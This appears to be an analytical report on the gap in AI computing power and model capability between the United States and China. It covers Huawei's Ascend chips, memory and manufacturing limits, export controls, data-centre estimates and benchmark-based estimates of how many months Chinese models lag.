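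Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, is faster than the 950 on this scale, at about 0.76 H100e. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted this drop in Huawei's roadmap and took it as a possible sign that the company was struggling to make advanced chips inside China. Using the 910C as Huawei's best chip would not change the chip lag much, because it is still slower than the H100 of 2022.

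The comparison per dollar depends on an assumed price for the 950DT, because no authoritative price is available. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. The B300 would offer 2.5 times as much speed per dollar if the 950DT's price were $15,000, and 5 times as much if it were $30,000. Chip prices also exclude the extra buildings, cables and network switches that slower chips need to provide the same computing power.

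Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put China's production at 200,000 AI chips, McGuire's central assumption for Huawei was 400,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, a number McGuire had used as an aggressive scenario. These differences matter less because Nvidia is so far ahead. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favour. In McGuire's scenarios for 2026, the share is under 3 per cent if Huawei makes one million chips and 4 to 5 per cent if it makes two million.

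### Why Huawei's chips are slower and scarcer

Export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, because both companies are improving and SMIC probably won't get Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

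Huawei could make up for lower density with larger pieces of silicon, known as dies, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one (the yield) is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors come out good. The same defect rate would spoil all but 12 per cent of dies of 800 mm², close to the largest size that the machines can print.

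This explains why the 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the larger die and 35 per cent for the smaller one. The 950 has about 40 per cent less silicon per chip, but on these assumptions Huawei gets about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer.

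For now, though, memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Korean and American companies make nearly all of it. Before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

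Huawei's output for 2026 reflects the shortage. Epoch AI's central estimate consists of

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a version of the 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory and has a bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Only about one chip in six contains Chinese HBM, and a third depend on foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have nearly 200 times as much computing power, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and its chips perform 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte.

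Packaging is the step that joins processor dies and memory into one chip. In its original roadmap, Huawei promised four times the speed of the 950 by late 2028, while SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them per package. China has decades of experience in packaging, so the plan is plausible. But a fault in assembly wastes every die and memory stack in the package, and TSMC is enlarging its packages too, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

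Software widens the gap further. The leading AI companies have spent years debugging CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, compared with roughly 76 to 80 per cent based on the chips' specifications. Good software can matter as much as the chip. In one test of a rack of Nvidia chips, replacing the program that ran the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip.

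This may be the easiest part of the gap for China to close. American controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI considers this process real but still at an early stage.

Other Chinese chip makers have the same problems with manufacturing and memory. Cambricon, probably the strongest of them, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, according to Cunningham. Iluvatar CoreX has reported that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 with better memory, so even a chip that clearly beat it would be well behind Nvidia's current chips. Counting every maker would probably favour the United States, because Google's chips alone added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025, by McGuire's estimate,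 while Cambricon's would have added about an eighth to Huawei's.

### Larger systems and stacked chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into a single system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that, with five times as many chips at a third of the speed, Huawei's system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's rack. It considers Huawei's systems arguably a generation ahead, even though its chips are a generation behind.

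The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but distant ones share lines that may be congested. The advertised 1 TB/s per chip is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and data may reach distant chips at a much lower rate. Huawei has not published the figures needed to determine how well the system works.

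Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. Spreading their experts over many chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store, and most messages between chips are tiny, so the speed of any one link matters less. Programmers must still keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

Building larger systems doesn't increase the number of chips, however. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill about 180 SuperPoDs. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put off selling the systems abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

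Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area without better chip-printing machines. It also shortens some of the wires inside the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei has begun with phone processors and reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre for the 2026 model. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding the layers, because US export controls don't cover it.

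AI chips are much harder to stack than phone processors. They produce hundreds of watts of heat rather than about ten, and their dies are larger, which makes it less likely that both dies in a stack will work. In Epoch AI's example, randomly paired phone dies would give a working stack half the time, but pairs of 800 mm² dies would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. Testing the dies before bonding them avoids some of this loss. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its much denser dies in 2028.

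### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI and McGuire both project that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's during 2027, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both used the companies' published roadmaps. Epoch AI compares the 4-bit speeds of Nvidia's Rubin (35 PFLOPS) and Huawei's Ascend 950 (2 PFLOPS). The ratio would fall to about 9 once Huawei shipped the Ascend 960, which the original roadmap scheduled for the last quarter of 2027 at twice the speed of the 950.

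Huawei then presented a faster roadmap in September 2026. Somala and Bye describe it as a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier plan. Shilov reported a planned cluster of 15,488 chips with a total speed of 120,000 PFLOPS, or 7.7 PFLOPS per chip. If that figure refers to 4-bit numbers, as seems likely, the next Ascend would be nearly four times as fast as the 950, and Rubin would be only four to five times as fast as the next Ascend. The 17-fold projection may therefore be out of date. But part of the improvement comes from redesigning the chip for low-precision formats, which would help less with training in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Taking the new roadmap into account, Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030.

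Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's production that year. It expects the gap by then to depend less on the supply of usable HBM, where Nvidia's advantage shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese factories expand, and more on computation per gigabyte, where Nvidia's advantage grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

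The 1 per cent figure is a deliberately narrow baseline. It excludes smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which together account for most of Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI finds that smuggling ten times the domestic supply of HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Its rough, optimistic scenario for 2030 has Chinese memory production growing 18-fold and Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100e. That would be more than ten times the 2028 projection for Huawei, but less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

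### What the chips deliver in practice

Peak speed and output say little about how long a real job takes. Cunningham modelled the performance that users would get and found that one Nvidia GB300 (a B300 sold as part of a larger system) is worth

- about two Ascend chips in memory capacity and bandwidth
- three to five in running finished models, known as inference
- eight to ten in frontier training

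These are engineering estimates based on specifications and a few published results. Nobody has published a test of the same frontier training run on both kinds of hardware.

The difference between inference and training comes largely from memory. A chip must read the parameters from memory before each calculation. In the time each chip takes to read one byte, the 950DT can perform 250 operations on 8-bit numbers and the B300 can perform about 620. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token. If the chips process fewer than about 125 tokens each time they read the parameters, memory limits both and the B300 is only twice as fast. Above about 310 tokens, arithmetic limits both and the B300 is five times as fast.

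A model generates its answers one token at a time, so a chip processes many tokens at once only if it serves many users together. The chip must also keep rereading each user's conversation, which makes memory matter even more. In training, the whole text is available from the start and a batch can contain millions of tokens, so Nvidia's faster arithmetic helps most there.

Network delays and breakdowns also slow training more than inference, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. In inference, a failure interrupts only the copy of the model running on that hardware. Cunningham assumes that Ascend chips reach 30 per cent utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 chips, and that a cluster makes progress 40 to 75 per cent of the time. At best, the cluster would run at 22.5 per cent of its peak speed. If an Nvidia cluster reaches 40 per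 cent, a fivefold gap in peak speed becomes a ninefold gap in training speed.

Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same run would take about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

The gap also depends on the stage of training. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which is inference, so Huawei's disadvantage there is probably closer to 3–5 than to 8–10. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, Chinese developers can move more of their training to Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for pre-training.

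### The largest sites

Training runs are easiest to organise when all the chips are in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used the result to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could power. Blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running.

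Cottier and Bye estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 19,000 H100e in March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August.

The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at roughly 7 per cent of its computing power, but the figures in Epoch AI's directory at the end of November give 5.5 per cent. Both sources estimate Horinger at 81,000 H100e, so the difference comes from Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), dated 12 August, lists the site at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts, which puts Horinger at 7.3 per cent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave the same power estimate when it was updated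 on 6 November, six days before Cottier and Bye published their study. By the end of the month, the directory listed 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI seems to have raised its estimate after the study appeared, either because the site grew or because new evidence came in.

The uncertainty about Horinger is much larger than this revision. Its interval alone runs from 2 to 10 per cent of the newer figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI had also cut its Horinger estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e on 6 November, according to its *AI data centers updates* (2026).

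Horinger has about a seventh of the power supply of Colossus 2 and an eighteenth of its computing power, so Nvidia's chips evidently do about 2.5 times as much computation for each unit of electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so it can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more electricity, provided it has enough chips.

Horinger is nevertheless large enough for any Chinese training run with a public estimate. Under Cunningham's best-case assumptions about utilisation and failures, the whole site could complete a run the size of Kimi K3 in about 16 days. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 11 months, longer than the nine months beyond which extra training time is no longer worthwhile. Colossus 2 could complete the Grok 4-sized run in about ten days at 40 per cent utilisation. So, at least since the summer of 2026, a shortage of chips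 at a single site can't explain why known Chinese runs have stayed below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chinese developers may have had to share sites like Horinger with other users, or may have preferred to wait for Nvidia chips.

### Chips that China did not make

Chinese developers do not depend on Chinese-made chips alone. They have at least four other sources of computing power.

Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what it can make without foreign help, because it stockpiled dies made by TSMC. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. Epoch AI adds that Huawei obtained them by ordering through another company. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, with two dies each, and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one each. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all of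 them.

Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips legally. For a long time the best one on sale was the H20, a deliberately weakened chip with about a sixth of the H200's processing power. Even Huawei seems to use H20s. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre in Wuhu holds 83,600 of them, nearly half of the AI chips there. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal about 3 million H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

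Smuggling is much harder to measure. To estimate how much HBM was smuggled, Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly supply Chinese buyers, treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggling, and converted it to memory at $15 a gigabyte. The result was enough memory for 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and legal sales could account for some of the extra revenue.

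Finally, Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. American rules long barred them from owning the best Nvidia chips but let them use the same chips over the internet. Counts of chips in China exclude these rented chips, though developers can train models on them just as well. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek, often cited as a Huawei customer, still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware.

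### American export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US government banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips. A revised rule in October 2023 also covered the H800, and Nvidia replaced that chip with the H20. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, and it allowed them again that summer. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would not restart exports of materials that American industry needed until it got its chips back. China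 then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which McGuire believes was a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips.

The administration announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the regulations on how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips.

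The next big change, on 19 November 2026, concerned rented chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Its stated aim is to stop these companies from training advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

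Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million for a data centre or a group of linked ones. The regulations define a chip's processing performance as its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies.

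The limit is low for a frontier run but would still allow smaller ones. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours, which 760 chips of the same speed could supply in about five months. If BIS enforces the rule, Chinese developers will lose access to large overseas clusters, and the gap in domestic chips will matter more than it has so far. The size of that effect can't be measured from models released in 2026, because developers trained them before the rule took effect.

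### China's share of the world's computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the best published estimate of the national gap, based on public data on more than 500 systems. In early 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of these systems' total performance and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Public records miss many systems, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose theirs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government needs better information, for instance from rules requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

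Chip sales offer a rough check for a later date. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026. Huawei's sales to that date amount to between 0.7 and 1.15 million H100e, depending on how much the older 910Bs count for. CSIS projected that China would also have about 2.7 million American-designed chips at the end of 2025. These would add about 0.4 million H100e if all were H20s, or 2.7 million if all were H800s. China's share of the world's stock would then be about 5 to 19 per cent. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for only about a year. Smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese makers would raise the total somewhat, and chips rented abroad would add to what Chinese developers can use.

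On these figures, the AI chips in China total between 1.1 and 3.9 million H100e. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

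## Benchmark comparisons of American and Chinese models

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals, yet the best Chinese model of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored about as high on Epoch AI's capability index as the best American models of that February. Other estimates put Kimi K3 one to six months behind. The estimates differ because they are based on different tests and different rules for converting scores into months.

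### Turning scores into months

Most published lags look backward. They give the time since the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is today. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which makes it a forecast. If both sides improve along straight lines and the leader is G points ahead, then

backward-looking lag = G / leader's growth rate

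forward-looking lag = G / follower's growth rate

If a leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 12, the leader reached the follower's current score 6.9 months ago, but the follower will need 8 months to reach the leader's current score. These two measures of the lag are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months for China. The Chinese trend line would take 11 months (90 per cent interval 8.7 to 14.4 months) to reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April without a general release.

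Trend lines reduce the effect of chance differences in release dates, but they also obscure a real change in the rate of progress until results from several more models confirm it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage solved. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Early language models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent ones would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale with the formula

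score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

The same difference in capability can produce a large gap in scores on one benchmark and almost none on an easier one. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 per cent and a model with a capability of 155 scores 73 per cent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the two models score 98 and 99 per cent.

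The fitting program estimates all of these numbers from the benchmark scores. It starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark, then adjusts all these values together to minimize the squared errors in its predicted scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models can get comparable capability scores without having taken any of the same tests, provided results from other models link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

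The ECI's main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A country whose developers concentrate on coding could have a short lag in coding and a long one elsewhere, and the ECI would show only the average. Many of the benchmark scores also come from outside testers, who set up their tests differently.

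### Why Epoch AI reported both seven months and four

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. To measure the gap on each day, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day on which the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

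In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The best open-weight models in that period all came from China, so this looks like a fall in China's lag from seven months to four. But the four-month figure looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's other results, because the average gap was 8 ECI points, and the frontier, at 14 points a year, takes nearly seven months to gain that many.

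The explanation is that Epoch AI used a generous rule for catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark results and recalculated the index from each. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so a model that scored lower in 94 out of 100 still qualified. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

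The rule shortens the lag by about two months, equivalent to 2.3 points. The remaining difference between six and seven months is too small to need much explanation. The 90 per cent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and the lower end equals exactly six months of progress at the usual rate. The frontier also advances in jumps, so dividing the gap by an average growth rate gives only an approximate lag.

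The one-point tolerance shortens the seven-month estimate by less than a month, so under similar rules the lag was about seven months for the whole period since 2023 and about six for early 2026. The open-weight lag had grown slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4

CAISI based its eight-month estimate on separate tests. In April 2026, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted each field equally. Its statistical model resembles the ECI's but gives each individual task its own difficulty. An AI model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's capability and the task's difficulty.

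In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
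| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 on six tests and far behind on three. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each had only one test, so those two tests made up 40 per cent of the overall result. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high as V4's. V4 would solve about 7 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

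Two of the three difficult tests are not public. CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and has not released it. The ARC Prize Foundation shares the ARC tasks with only a few outside parties. This pattern supports a common objection to Chinese scores, that developers train their models towards public tests. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and considers such training a plausible reason.

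The public tests were also easier, though, and easy tests compress differences in scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 scored 90, but GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times as high. On the ARC tasks its odds were 4.4 times as high, so the two tests differ less in odds than in their score gaps of 6 and 33 points. Compression doesn't explain the whole pattern, because on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience neither model scored near the maximum and the odds differed by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. Test secrecy doesn't explain it all either, because V4 was furthest behind on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing training platform. V4 probably benefited somewhat from familiar tests and was also weaker at unfamiliar or longer tasks.

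A second objection is that CAISI has a stake in the result. It belongs to the US standards agency, NIST, and the Trump administration directed it in the AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its work is part of NIST's effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI alone decided to give cybersecurity as much weight as mathematics.

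CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly. In Epoch AI's data, V4 has an ECI of 149.2, less than a point below GPT-5, which came out 8.5 months earlier. Epoch AI independently found about the same gap using a different, mostly public set of tests, so bias in the private tests is unlikely to have produced CAISI's eight-month estimate.

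However, V4 was probably not the best Chinese model of April 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.0, four days earlier. On Epoch AI's trend line, V4 was about nine months behind at its release and K2.6 about seven and a half. A country's lag depends on its best model, so testing only the most famous one can overstate the lag. CAISI tests one model at a time. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) judged the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the American leaders.

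### Kimi K3: one month behind or five

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was one common reaction. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

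scaling01 measured K3's lag on two indexes and got very different answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines its benchmarks into an index with fixed weights. There K3 scored above Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so its lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 161 and 133 days earlier, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave longer lags on both indexes, at 2.9 and 6.1 months.

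K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, its score was 157.3, still between the same two American models, so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's trend line for the American frontier reached 157.3 around 10 February, which implies a lag of 5.1 months. The 90 per cent interval for K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months.

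The two indexes disagree because they test different skills. Fifty-eight per cent of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. K3 is especially good at both. Axios reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. scaling01 found that it matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips.

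The preliminary ECI also drew on hard mathematics, factual recall and chess puzzles. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no comparably hard mathematics, no tests with very long documents and no cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3 on cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the leading American models, though above GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. The assessment used few benchmarks, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

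The method of combining scores also matters. With fixed weights, a gain on an easy benchmark counts as much as the same gain on an equally weighted hard one. The ECI accounts for difficulty, so it is harder to raise by improving on a few popular tests. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. The lag of one or two months is the relevant figure for whether chip controls deprive Chinese companies of good coding assistants. For the broader question of how far a hardware gap holds back capability, the five-month lag on the ECI is the better estimate.

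### Gaps in per cent

Some widely quoted comparisons give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent.

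Small percentage differences in score can correspond to a lag of many months. On the ECI, K3 was 3.2 per cent below Fable 5 and about five months behind. GPT-4 was only 22 per cent below Fable 5, although more than three years separate them. These percentages depend on each scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for both the ECI and user-vote ratings.

User votes also measure something narrower than capability. Most people ask questions that both models can answer well, so style often decides the vote. Being months behind on research mathematics may lose a model very few votes. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer by ten to one. If the top model is rated 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so users would prefer its answer 56 per cent of the time.

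### Models that American companies hold back

Public benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test, and American companies sometimes withhold their strongest models. scaling01 argues that K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models over legal uncertainty about those models' cyber and weapons-related capabilities.

Holding back a model has a large effect on the forward-looking lag but little effect on the backward-looking one. scaling01 estimates the ECI of Mythos Preview at 161, well above K3's, and Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026. Adding a model of that strength on that date would raise the lower end of K3's backward-looking range from 4.4 to 4.7 months and leave the upper end at 5.3, because American companies had already publicly released models almost as good as K3. Each unreleased model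 has more effect on the forward-looking lag because it adds to the distance that Chinese developers still have to cover.

Using internal dates for only one country's models can also mislead. Moonshot and Anthropic both finished their models, K3 and Mythos Preview, some time before announcing them. A fair comparison would use the completion date for every model, but companies rarely publish those dates. scaling01 suggests that American developers test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true lag.

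Epoch AI's data show some sign of a pause in releases. After Fable 5 on 9 June, no American model had set a new public record by 1 September, when the trend line stood at 165.2 and the actual record at 162.5. The companies may have had better models they did not release, or progress may have been slower that summer.

### Scores that take more tokens

A model can often improve its score by writing out more reasoning before it answers. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's benchmark results all come from its maximum-effort setting, where it typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3's successor generated 150 million tokens on the firm's index, compared with a median of 87 million for models in its price range.

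Differences in token use matter more for a country short of chips. If two models have the same number of active parameters, the one that writes 1.7 times as many tokens needs at least 1.7 times as much computing power to do the same work. A model can therefore match another's benchmark score and still have a disadvantage that appears only when a company tries to serve millions of users.

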